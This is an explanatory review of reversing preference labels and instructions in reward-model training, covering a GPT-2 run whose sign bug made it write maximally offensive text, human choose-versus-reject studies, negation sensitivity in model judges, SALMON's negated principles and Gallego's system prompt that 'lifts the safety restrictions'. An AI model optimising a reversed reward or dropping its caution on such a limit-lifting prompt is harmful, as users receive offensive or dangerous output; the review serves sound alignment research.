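Some reversed instructions are requests that a judge would rather the model refused. In the earlier example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and one response declines while the other recommends an app. Under "give a harmless answer", a judge prefers the refusal. Under "give a harmful answer", a judge who asks which response follows the instruction will pick the app, but one who asks which response a model ought to give may still pick the refusal.

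For the second kind of judge, approval is $q + w\,a$ under both instructions. A larger lead in harmlessness therefore makes the reversed label more likely to be wrong, whereas a larger lead in the attribute would normally make it more likely to be correct. Developers have to decide whether a label records compliance with the instruction or approval of the response, because reversal may be correct for compliance and wrong for approval of the same pair.

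Labeling guidelines often mix a requested attribute with general rules about acceptable content. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book. They also told the labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was positive. The labels therefore reflected both happiness and acceptability, and the rule about offensive text would make just as much sense if the request had been for sad text.

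### The model that learned to write the worst text

The same project produced an accidental experiment in reversing approval. Ziegler and colleagues worked at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained a reward model $r$ on the human choices and then used reinforcement learning to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the model it started from. The second term is the usual KL penalty for drifting from $\rho$. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that when training worked as intended, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

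During one run, a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Presumably one flip negated the whole formula and the other cancelled the change to the penalty, so that training in effect maximised

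$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Training now pushed the model toward fluent text that the labelers would rate as low as possible. Because they had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". To prevent a repeat, they suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, so that any labeler could halt training.

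The bug separates two things that are easy to confuse, minimising approval and following the opposite instruction. In the notation used above, they have different scores:

$$\text{minimising approval: } -q(y) - w\,a(y), \qquad \text{following the opposite: } q(y) - w\,a(y)$$

Minimising approval and inverting the instruction both reverse the requested attribute, but minimising approval also reverses the qualities wanted under either instruction. People asked for the saddest continuation, with the same rule about explicit content, would have chosen something sad and inoffensive. Similarly, in the photosynthesis example, the response with the least approval under "briefly" is C, the long and wrong explanation, while the best response under "at length" is B, the long and correct one.

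The text stayed fluent because the KL penalty protected fluency. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. In a run without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". So the bug reversed the quality that the labelers had rated but left the shared one, fluency, intact.

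Swapping every label in a dataset while keeping the original instructions would train a reward model on the same reversed target. Also replacing each instruction with its opposite is meant to prevent this, but it can't correct a pair like A and C.

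## Do people and model judges reverse their verdicts when the question is reversed?

Label reversal changes the instruction, but a developer can also keep the instruction and reverse the judge's question. Someone who picks response A when asked which explanation is better should pick response B when asked which is worse. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes this, since B's chance of losing is A's chance of winning. Psychologists have tested the assumption since the 1990s and found that it doesn't always hold for people. Survey researchers and people who study model judges have found similar failures when they turn a statement into its opposite.

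### Choosing one option or rejecting the other

In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked some people to choose one of two options and others to reject one. In each pair, the "enriched" option had more good features and more bad ones, while the "impoverished" option had mostly neutral features. In one problem, participants imagined that they were on a jury deciding which parent would get sole custody of a child after a messy divorce.

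| Parent A (impoverished) | Parent B (enriched) |
|---|---|
| Average income | Above-average income |
| Average health | Minor health problems |
| Average working hours | Lots of work-related travel |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | Very close relationship with the child |
| Relatively stable social life | Extremely active social life |

Asked which parent should get custody, 64% of one group named Parent B. Asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% of another group also named Parent B. If rejecting were the exact opposite of choosing, that second figure would have been 36%. The two shares add up to 119% instead of 100%, so if the groups held similar views, at least 19% of people would have named Parent B in answer to both questions.

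Shafir explained this by a principle he called compatibility, which says that good features weigh more when people choose and bad features weigh more when they reject. Suppose Parent B has 4 points of good features and 4 points of bad ones, while Parent A has none of either and so scores 0. If people multiply the good points by 1.5 when choosing, Parent B scores 6 − 4 = 2 and wins. If they multiply the bad points by 1.5 when rejecting, Parent B scores 4 − 6 = −2 and loses. Similarly, if one explanation of photosynthesis has an excellent analogy and a factual slip, and another is plain and adequate, people might pick the first both when asked which is better and when asked which is worse.

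Another experiment comes closer to reversing an instruction, because it replaced an adjective with its opposite. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) describes how Downs and Shafir asked Americans in the 1990s to compare pairs of public figures. Of those asked whether Ronald Reagan or John Major was more confident, 61% said Reagan, and of those asked which was more insecure, 71% also said Reagan. The participants knew much more about Reagan, so they could more easily think of examples of either quality. Not every pair's results were this extreme, but people tended to pick the better-known person across both adjectives. A response with a lot of varied material might likewise seem both more formal and more casual than a short one.

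### Attempts to repeat the custody result

Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. The project concluded that the effect was small and in the opposite direction to Shafir's, as quoted in FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues then repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online (*Accentuation and compatibility*, 2021). The table covers the seven problems with two options. Each cell gives the percentage of people who chose the enriched option, the percentage who rejected it and the sum of the two.

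| Problem | Shafir (1993) | Replication (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent for custody | 64 + 55 = 119 | 54.3 + 47.5 = 101.8 |
| Holiday destination | 67 + 48 = 115 | 44.4 + 51.4 = 95.8 |
| University course | 75 + 35 = 110 | 54.5 + 40.6 = 95.1 |
| First pair of lotteries | 75 + 50 = 125 | 81.7 + 31.3 = 113.0 |
| Second pair of lotteries | 77 + 40 = 117 | 85.2 + 33.4 = 118.6 |
| Ice cream flavour | 72 + 45 = 117 | 56.4 + 46.9 = 103.3 |
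| Election candidate | 21 + 92 = 113 | 9.3 + 70.9 = 80.2 |

Shafir's result clearly replicated only in the two lottery problems. The election problem and the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, showed the opposite effect. The average effect across all eight problems was close to zero.

Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for accentuation, an explanation Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. Wedell argued that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to any difference between the options when choosing. An attractive enriched option then does better when people choose than when they reject, so its choice and rejection rates add up to more than 100%. An unattractive one does worse when people choose, so its rates add up to less than 100%. The lotteries and the election candidate fit this pattern.

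The two explanations have different consequences for preference labels. Accentuation makes the answers to one question more lopsided than the answers to the other, but the majority should still favor the same option under both, as it did in all seven replicated problems in the table. Compatibility can reverse the majority's preference. In the original custody problem, most people chose Parent B both when asked which parent should be awarded custody and when asked which should be denied it. In Shafir's other two-option problems, the majority favored the same option under both questions or the vote to reject was tied.

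Shafir and Cheek replied that the custody problem no longer tested compatibility because people's views of the features had changed. In new surveys, people rated some of Parent A's supposedly neutral features, such as average working hours, as quite positive. Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the problem using features that people now rated as good, bad or neutral. In one version, 71% of people chose the enriched parent when asked who should be awarded custody, and 57% chose that parent when asked who should be denied it, for a total of 128%. In the other, the total was 119%. They had also run the original problem in 2021 and, like the replicators, did not get the 1993 result.

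The replication team objected that Shafir had not published ratings of the features in 1993, so there was no baseline for measuring change. They also pointed out that the new experiments covered only one of the eight problems, and that nobody had preregistered the cutoffs for picking features. They argued that the theory becomes hard to test if any failure can be explained by outdated features.

The new experiments are good evidence that the effect exists when one option has much stronger merits and faults than the other. They provide little evidence about how often it would occur with ordinary pairs, because Shafir and Cheek chose the features to create that contrast. In preference data, the effect is most likely to matter when an ambitious but flawed response is paired with a safe, ordinary one.

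### Reversed statements in surveys

Questionnaires often contain *reversed items*, statements worded so that disagreement counts as agreement with the other statements. Suppose readers rate an explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To measure clarity, a researcher keeps the answer to "the explanation is clear" as it is, but subtracts the answer to "the explanation is confusing" from 6. If a reader strongly disagrees that the explanation is confusing, it gets the top score for clarity. This is a form of label reversal, except that the reader has seen both statements.

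Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, distinguish three properties of such statements. A statement can point in the opposite direction to the rest of the questionnaire, contain a negation, or use the opposite concept. The table compares four statements, taking the direction of the first as the usual one.

| Statement | Reversed? | Negated? | Opposite concept? |
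|---|---|---|---|
| "The explanation is clear" | No | No | No |
| "The explanation is not clear" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The explanation is confusing" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The explanation is not confusing" | No | Yes | Yes |

Reversed items help detect and offset *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this effect is about 10% in people. A reader who agrees with everything rates a text too high on "clear" and, once that item is reverse-scored, too low on "confusing", so the errors offset each other in the average. But Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, warn that reversed items can also make a questionnaire less reliable and recommend using them with caution.

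Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) measured the problem most directly in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*. They counted a *misresponse* when someone answered a statement and its reversed version on the same side of the neutral point, for instance by agreeing with both. This happened about 20% of the time across four experiments and an analysis of published data. Earlier simulations had suggested that half that rate was enough to cause problems.

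Swain and colleagues argue that people make mistakes because some statements take more steps to compare with what they believe. A reader who thinks an explanation is clear can agree with "it is clear" at once. To answer "it is not confusing", the same reader has to notice that clear and confusing are opposites and then account for the "not". Each step takes time and can go wrong. The usual explanations, carelessness and acquiescence, did not fit the pattern of answers and response times. Baumgartner and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they answered, and also concluded that difficulty may matter more than researchers had assumed.

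Some of these misresponses may be honest opinions. An explanation can be neither clear nor confusing, so a reader can consistently disagree with both statements, though agreeing with both is harder to defend. A 20% misresponse rate therefore isn't the same as a 20% error rate in people's opinions, but it does show that researchers can't reliably infer the answer to one statement from the answer to its opposite.

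### Model judges and "should not"

Models also lean towards particular answers. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun tested models on 37,975 question variations and found that they favoured "No" in English, the opposite of the human tendency to agree. In the paper's own tests, some models strongly favoured "Yes" and others "No". A model that leans towards one word will give different verdicts depending on whether that word means approval or disapproval.

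Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this with 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Sixteen models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Each model answered each version 30 times. Two further versions also mentioned the goal, as in "He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", so they tested more than negation.

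Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the different wordings:

$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

Here $P_f$ is the endorsement rate under wording $f$. A model scores 0 if its verdict never depends on the wording, and 1 if it always endorses the action under one wording and never under another. The table shows the rates for the two simplest wordings.

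| Models | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1–4 billion parameters) | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models usually disagreed with both statements, rejecting "should" 76% of the time and "should not" 77%. The scoring rule counted rejections of "should not" as endorsements. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 73% of the time under "should" and 59% under "should not". Across all four wordings, the index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small models. Reasoning before answering seemed to help, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

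Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required would disagree with both "he should" and "he should not", so rejecting a prohibition doesn't necessarily mean endorsing the action. Elkins and Chun therefore treat the endorsement rate as an upper bound. They also had people read 198 of the responses, including the models' written reasons. Only one expressed the view that the action was permissible but not required, so this possibility explains very little of the result.

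But the readers found that 39 of 102 responses that the scoring rule counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and 25 of those 39 gave reasons against it. A model could disagree that the repairman should not rob the store and then explain why robbing it would be wrong. The models had to give a verdict before their reasons, and the prompt didn't define what "agree" and "disagree" referred to, so some may have used "disagree" to mean that they disapproved of the robbery. Elkins and Chun used the human readings to estimate how often models really supported the action, and got 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The models' views seem to have been more stable than their verdicts, but an automated pipeline would turn the verdicts into labels.

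A judge can also answer "no" to both questions because the rule is silent. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the example of a school policy that students can't use AI for their homework. If a student uses AI to quiz herself on course material, a judge may be unwilling to say that the policy permits this or that it prohibits it. Dong and colleagues therefore ask both questions and average the results:

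$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the judge says the policy permits the case, and $q'$ is 1 if the judge says the policy prohibits it. Two "no" answers give 0.5, which records the judge as undecided. Asking only the second question and reversing the "no" would give 1, a clear verdict that the policy permits the case.

### A reversed question that made judges look inconsistent

Apparent failures of reversal can also come from a mistake in the test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured whether model judges give the same verdict when a question is reworded. In an earlier version of the benchmark, some prompts asked whether a response was accurate and others asked whether it contained factual errors. "Yes" meant that the response was good in the first case and bad in the second, but the scoring treated both as the same verdict. A judge that answered both questions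 correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recognised the mistake because every judge appeared to contradict itself at nearly the same rate, whereas the ability to handle negation should vary between models. They withdrew the earlier data and rewrote the prompts so that all of them ask in the same direction. Flipping the answers to reversed questions before comparing them would also have fixed the scoring, but they regard understanding a reversed question as a separate skill from giving stable verdicts.

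Model judges change some of their verdicts when a question is reworded without being reversed. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges each question twice in the same words and then in different words. Verdicts agreed less often across the two wordings than across the identical questions. The difference was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true. It was 4.5 points when they picked the better of two responses, the task closest to preference labeling, but this drop was too uncertain to count as practically important once the analysis allowed for similarities between models from the same developer.

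### People who disagree with themselves

Human annotators don't always repeat their verdicts either. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in two datasets for cases where the same person rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers *non-attitudes*, since the annotator probably had no real preference and gave a number only because the task required one.

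In the other dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each annotator's ratings within a pair. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a similar request worded differently. Three pairs are few for estimating a general rate, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the prompts.

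Annotators who were less consistent also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent ratings therefore won't always cancel out in a large dataset. The new verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, however, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

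### Using reversed questions to make labels

Asking annotators which response is worse and marking the other one as chosen may produce different labels from asking which is better. The simplest precaution is to ask every question in the same direction. A project that has to mix directions should record which question each label came from. Otherwise, a reward model might learn the difference between the questions as if it were a difference between the responses.

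Developers can also test reversal on a sample of pairs. If $p_{\text{better}}$ is the share of judges who name response A as better and $p_{\text{worse}}$ is the share who name it as worse, consistent judges who must always pick one response will satisfy

$$p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}} = 1$$

Elkins and Chun use the same check for "should" and "should not". It can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that individuals are consistent. If 50 out of 100 people name A as better and 50 name A as worse, the two proportions add up to 1. This happens if the two groups are different people and everyone is consistent, but also if they are the same people and nobody is consistent.

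The same judges need to answer both the original question and the reversed one, preferably some time apart. They should also answer the original question twice, because some will change their minds even without a reversal. Suppose judges repeat their verdict 90% of the time when the question stays the same, but reverse it only 75% of the time when the question is reversed. Reversal then accounts for a loss of 15 percentage points in consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that this subtraction can mislead when judges are very inconsistent, since such judges have little agreement to lose. The researchers don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

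If reversed questions produced errors at the rate that Swain and colleagues found in surveys, labels would become much less accurate. If a random 20% of labels came out backwards, labels that would otherwise be 90% correct would be only 74% correct, because $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Picking the worse of two responses may be easier than answering a reversed survey item, so the real loss could be smaller. It should help to keep questions short, for example by asking "which is longer?" instead of "which one fails to be brief?". Judges also need a way to declare a tie or say that the question doesn't apply.

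When a developer reverses a label by rule, nobody answers the second question, so these failures can't show up in the dataset. Every pair gets opposite labels under the two questions, including pairs where a person would have picked the same response both times. A reward model trained on this data could also score well on test pairs made by the same rule, even where its verdicts differ from those of real readers.

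## Can one comparison be reused, with its label reversed, under the opposite instruction?

A developer who has one reliable comparison can get a second training example from it by reversing the instruction and swapping the label. Researchers have tried this with written principles and with *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The models they trained learned to change their behaviour on request, but few experiments checked whether the reversed labels were correct.

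### Negated principles in SALMON

Sun and colleagues wrote ten principles for judging responses, with names such as Concise, Ethical, Specific, and Honest and Accurate. They made training examples for their reward model in four steps:

1. A language model wrote two responses to a prompt and compared them under each principle. The score for a principle was the difference between the log probabilities of picking A and picking B.
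2. The researchers drew a random subset of the principles and replaced some of these, again at random, with negative versions.
3. They reversed the score difference for each negated principle.
4. The principle with the largest difference, in either direction, decided the label.

In the paper's worked example, Concise, Ethical and Specific are drawn, and Ethical is negated. For simplicity, each response in the example has its own score.

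| Principle | Response A | Response B | A's lead | A's lead with Ethical negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ethical has the largest difference, so it determines the label. The negation changes the winner from B to A. The reward model then receives both responses and a guideline that lists the three principles. The guideline includes the instruction to "avoid producing content that is free from offensive, discriminatory, or harmful material" and calls for a response that meets all the criteria.

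Let $d_k$ be A's lead under principle $k$, and let $s_k$ be −1 for a negated principle and 1 for any other. The rule is then

$$\text{choose A if } s_m d_m > 0, \qquad m = \arg\max_k |d_k|$$

Negating a principle reverses which response leads on it but doesn't change the size of the lead, so the same principle still decides the label. The label therefore reverses only if that principle is negated. In the example, B would still have been chosen if Concise or Specific had been negated.

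This rule gives some protection to shared quality. In the photosynthesis example, A (correct, 40 words) leads C (wrong, 300 words) by 1 in brevity and by 2 in quality. Suppose the draw contains two principles, a negated "Concise" and an ordinary "Honest and Accurate", and the judge's scores match those leads. The accuracy principle decides the label because its lead is larger, so A rightly stays the chosen response. A and B are both correct, so brevity decides between them and the label reverses. With these two principles, the rule reverses a label only when the lead in the attribute is larger than the lead in shared quality, which is the condition derived earlier for a correct reversal.

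This protection depends on Honest and Accurate being drawn. Without it, the negated Concise may decide the label and make the wrong explanation the chosen one. The scores also measure how confident the judge is rather than how much the responses differ. A judge could be almost certain that a 40-word answer is more concise than a 50-word one, and this trivial difference could outweigh a factual error that the judge was less sure about.

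### A negative version of "concise" that asks for no answer

The wording of the negative principles matters too. Under the positive version of the Concise principle, the response should address the task efficiently and give the necessary information succinctly, while under the negative version it should "circumvent directly addressing the task" or answering the question.

The negative version is a contrary of the original principle, because a response can fail both. Response B answers the question at length, so it is neither succinct nor evasive. The negative version also inverts the wrong part. The original principle combines a request to answer with a request to be succinct, and the negative version reverses the first and drops the second. A reply of "That's a complicated subject" would satisfy the negative version, though it is shorter than any of the photosynthesis explanations.

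The scores come from comparisons under the positive principle, so a mismatch can produce a bad label. Suppose A and B both answer the question directly, and the judge prefers A because it is shorter. The reversed label makes B the better response under an instruction to avoid answering, even though that instruction gives no reason to prefer either. Pairs like this would train the reward model to treat long answers as evasive. The reversed label is correct when one response answers the question and the other dodges it, provided that the judge based its preference on that difference.

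The list of principles already included a better opposite of conciseness, Comprehensive, which calls for "extensive and relevant details". The judge scored every pair separately under that principle. Those scores would have provided labels for a request for length without assuming that the less concise response was the more comprehensive one.

The negated version of Ethical has a smaller mismatch. The positive principle also forbids the model to take part in or endorse risky activities, but the negative version in the worked example leaves this out. If B won under Ethical because A politely endorsed something risky, the reversed label would wrongly mark A as the more offensive response.

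### What the SALMON experiments measured

Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, Dromedary-2. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades chatbot answers, rose from 6.91 to 7.37 after reinforcement learning. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained on far more human labels, scored 6.88. These scores reflect the whole training method, and the negated principles were a small part of it.

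Another experiment bears more directly on negation. The researchers took pairs with human labels and added a sentence in which a response praises itself as helpful, accurate and safe, to see whether this would mislead the reward model. With ordinary principles about helpfulness, the model agreed with the human labels 17.3% of the time. With principles such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", agreement rose to 89.8%. On the unaltered pairs, switching to these principles lowered agreement slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%.

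The reward model followed a prohibition. Sun and colleagues credit the negated principles in its training data, but they report no reward model trained without those principles in the main results or appendices. A model trained only on positive principles might have followed the prohibition just as well. The experiment also tested a request to avoid one specific fault, which is easier to interpret than the opposite of a broad virtue like being ethical.

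### Training on each pair twice

Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, used reversal more directly. Ordinary safety training makes a model cautious everywhere, and he wanted developers to be able to adjust that caution through the system prompt. A model first answered a request, then criticised its answer and rewrote it to be safer. Each pair of answers became two training examples for DPO.

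| System prompt | User's message | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for safe answers | Same in both | Revised answer | First answer |
| Lifts the safety restrictions | Same in both | First answer | Revised answer |

Gallego justifies the swap by saying that the two system prompts are opposites. With $y_1$ for the revised answer, $y_0$ for the first one, $s_1$ for the safe system prompt and $s_0$ for the unrestricted one, he writes

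$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x, s_1) = 1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x, s_0) = P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x, s_0)$$

The second equals sign holds for any scores, but the first is exact only when the two answers have the same shared quality. Training doesn't need exact equality, because the labels record only which answer wins, not by how much. But if the rewrite also corrects a factual error, the revised answer may be better under both system prompts, and the example with the reversed label would teach the model to prefer the error.

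Gallego compared this method with ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs with only the safe system prompt. He then gave the models adversarial requests under each system prompt, and GPT-4 classified whether each response matched the setting.

| Model | Matched the safe setting | Matched the unrestricted setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes (7 billion parameters), original | 73% | 85% |
| With ordinary DPO | 96% | 12% |
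| With both versions of each pair | 100% | 100% |
| SOLAR (10.7 billion parameters), original | 88% | 65% |
| With ordinary DPO | 100% | 0% |
| With both versions of each pair | 100% | 96% |

Ordinary DPO made the models cautious even when the system prompt told them not to be. The reversed examples prevented this without making the models less safe under the safe setting. Both methods used the same pairs, so this is good evidence that the reversed examples caused the difference, which the SALMON experiments could not show. The models trained on both versions had average scores on four general benchmarks at least as high as those of the original models.

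The method also worked when Gallego added examples in which a model answers either as an honest assistant or as a fictional character. Averaged over the four settings, OpenHermes matched the system prompt 98% of the time and SOLAR 96%, compared with 74% and 72% for ordinary DPO.

The conditions of these tests favour reversal. A cautious and an uncautious answer to an adversarial request differ sharply in the attribute that the system prompt controls, so other differences matter less. The classifier also checked only whether a response fitted the setting, not whether it was accurate or well written. With everyday requests, the revised answer might differ from the first only in wording, and the reversed label would then train the model to produce clumsier answers.

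The unrestricted system prompt lifts a restriction, which resembles withdrawing an instruction and gives no reason to prefer the less cautious answer. Swapping the label treats that answer as preferred rather than just allowed, and the evaluation did the same by counting cautious answers as failures. A developer who only wanted to allow less cautious answers would need different labels.

### Writing a separate response for each instruction

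This method treated safety as either on or off. To handle qualities that come in degrees, *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) starts from detailed rubrics for writing styles. One rubric is for absurd, unconventional prose, so text in plain standard English scores low on it.

A capable "teacher" model received a writing task, a rubric and a target, which was a low, moderate or extremely high score. It wrote a response to hit that target, and also condensed the rubric and target into a short system prompt. Any two targets then produced two training examples. For the task of reviewing a film, they might be:

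| System prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fragmented, illogical text full of unexpected connections | The absurd review | The conventional review |
| Write in a clear, concise and completely conventional style | The conventional review | The absurd review |

The labels swap as before, but here the teacher wrote each review to suit the system prompt under which it wins. When a developer reverses an ordinary comparison, the losing response becomes the winner under an instruction it was not written to follow. Tailoring the reviews makes both labels more likely to be correct, but it requires generating new responses.

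It also removes the need for an opposite instruction. The moderate version of the rubric calls for some unusual phrasing in a generally understandable text. Under this system prompt, the moderate review should beat both the conventional one and the absurd one. No negation of "be absurd" would produce both labels. In the photosynthesis example, a request for about 120 words makes response D better than both the 40-word and the 300-word explanations.

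Gallego had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grade the teachers' responses from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 96.3 when aimed at an extremely high score and 14.1 when aimed at a low one, while o3-mini's averaged 97.9 and 23.1. The responses differed in the intended way according to this judge. Nobody checked whether readers would prefer the intended response in each pair.

He then trained five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters on the 900 examples. The same judge graded their writing, and a response counted as correct if its grade fell in the range for the requested level. Accuracy rose for every model, for instance from 60% to 83% for Mistral Nemo and from 68% to 77% for Phi-4. He compared the trained models with the untrained ones, so the results don't separate the effect of the swapped labels from that of seeing the teacher's responses. The tests also reused the system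 prompts from training, so they don't show whether the models would follow new descriptions of style.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) reverses the label on a pair under a new prompt that describes what the failed response did achieve. When the researchers shuffled these new prompts among the pairs, keeping the same number of reversed labels, the reversed examples gave only part of the benefit. This suggests that a reversed label works better when the newly chosen response satisfies the new instruction.

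### Finding two contexts instead of an opposite

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* takes more care over this match. Its Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets contain the more than 20,000 examples mentioned earlier, whose labels reverse between two contexts. The researchers wanted contexts that reasonable people might have, so they told GPT-4 Turbo to choose unrelated criteria "rather than picking direct opposites".

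In one example, a user wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is coverage of nutritional facts and history, and the second is coverage of the economic impact on the food industry. One response covers vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza, while the other covers sales and supply chains. Each response is better under its own criterion, but neither criterion is the negation of the other, because an essay could satisfy both or neither.

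Starting from two criteria avoids several of the problems with reversal. Both responses have to be high-quality, so a difference in correctness is less likely to decide the label. The losing response also has a merit of its own, whereas the loser under "be brief" may just be a worse answer that is also longer. However, this method can't reuse an existing comparison, because someone has to write the responses to fit the criteria.

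The method also discards a lot of data. The researchers started with 42,000 prompts, after removing those with an explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, then checked them against a list of requirements, with instructions to reject doubtful ones. It next wrote a scenario for each criterion, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and checked the results again. If one half of a pair failed, the researchers dropped both halves. Only 11,167 pairs remained, about 27% of the original number of prompts.

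The researchers then judged 100 examples with criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels, whereas the paper puts the usual agreement between human annotators on ordinary preference questions at about 65%. But the researchers had created the dataset themselves and had deliberately filtered out ambiguous cases. The results show that carefully selected reversals can be reliable, but the same agreement rates can't be assumed for labels that a developer reverses by rule.

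### Can reward models follow the reversal?

Without the context, every model scored close to 50% on these datasets, as their balanced design implies. The table shows how often some of the models picked the correct response with the context.

| Model | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), before instruction training | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
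| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model trained on the reversal data | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Scenarios are harder because the model has to work out what the user would care about. Training on the reversal data helped with both kinds of context, though the test examples came from the same process as the training data. But accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.7%, on a separate dataset whose system prompts called for different responses.

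The same researchers also reversed the usual criterion, telling models that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction should disagree with most of the original labels, but many models' judgments barely changed. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time under the normal criterion and 86.5% under the reversed one. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction much better, with agreement falling from 86.0% to 30.9%.

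Training on the reversal data helped here too, but only partly. On human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, when the context requested bad examples, training lowered the Mistral reward model's agreement with the original labels from 64.8% to 51.8%. The trained model agreed with 77.2% of these labels when given no context, so a full reversal would have lowered agreement to about 23%. Learning to switch between two reasonable criteria evidently doesn't teach a model to reverse its quality judgments. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

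A later test, *EVALUESTEER* (2025), also used balanced pairs on which a model without context should score no better than chance. Reward models were more accurate when told about a user's values or preferred style, but their accuracy in the best setting was still more than 25% below the benchmark's oracle level.

### Reversing the examples instead of the instruction

A developer can show a model some of a user's earlier choices rather than describing the preference in words. *Personalised reward models* learn to infer from these examples what the user would prefer next. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the examples then serves as an opposite instruction.

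Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this idea to diagnose models that compress each user's choices into a list of numbers. They created an opposite user by swapping every label. In a working model based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the average values in the list changed sign. In a failed model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had learned to give every user the same scores, the values hardly changed.

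Kim and Kim then trained models to produce this mirror image, an invented user with exactly opposite preferences. A real person like this would be strange, since they would prefer a false explanation to a true one whenever the original user had chosen the true one. But the opposite preferences don't need to belong to a real person, because the method uses the invented user to shape how the model represents users and trains its reward predictions on real users' labels.

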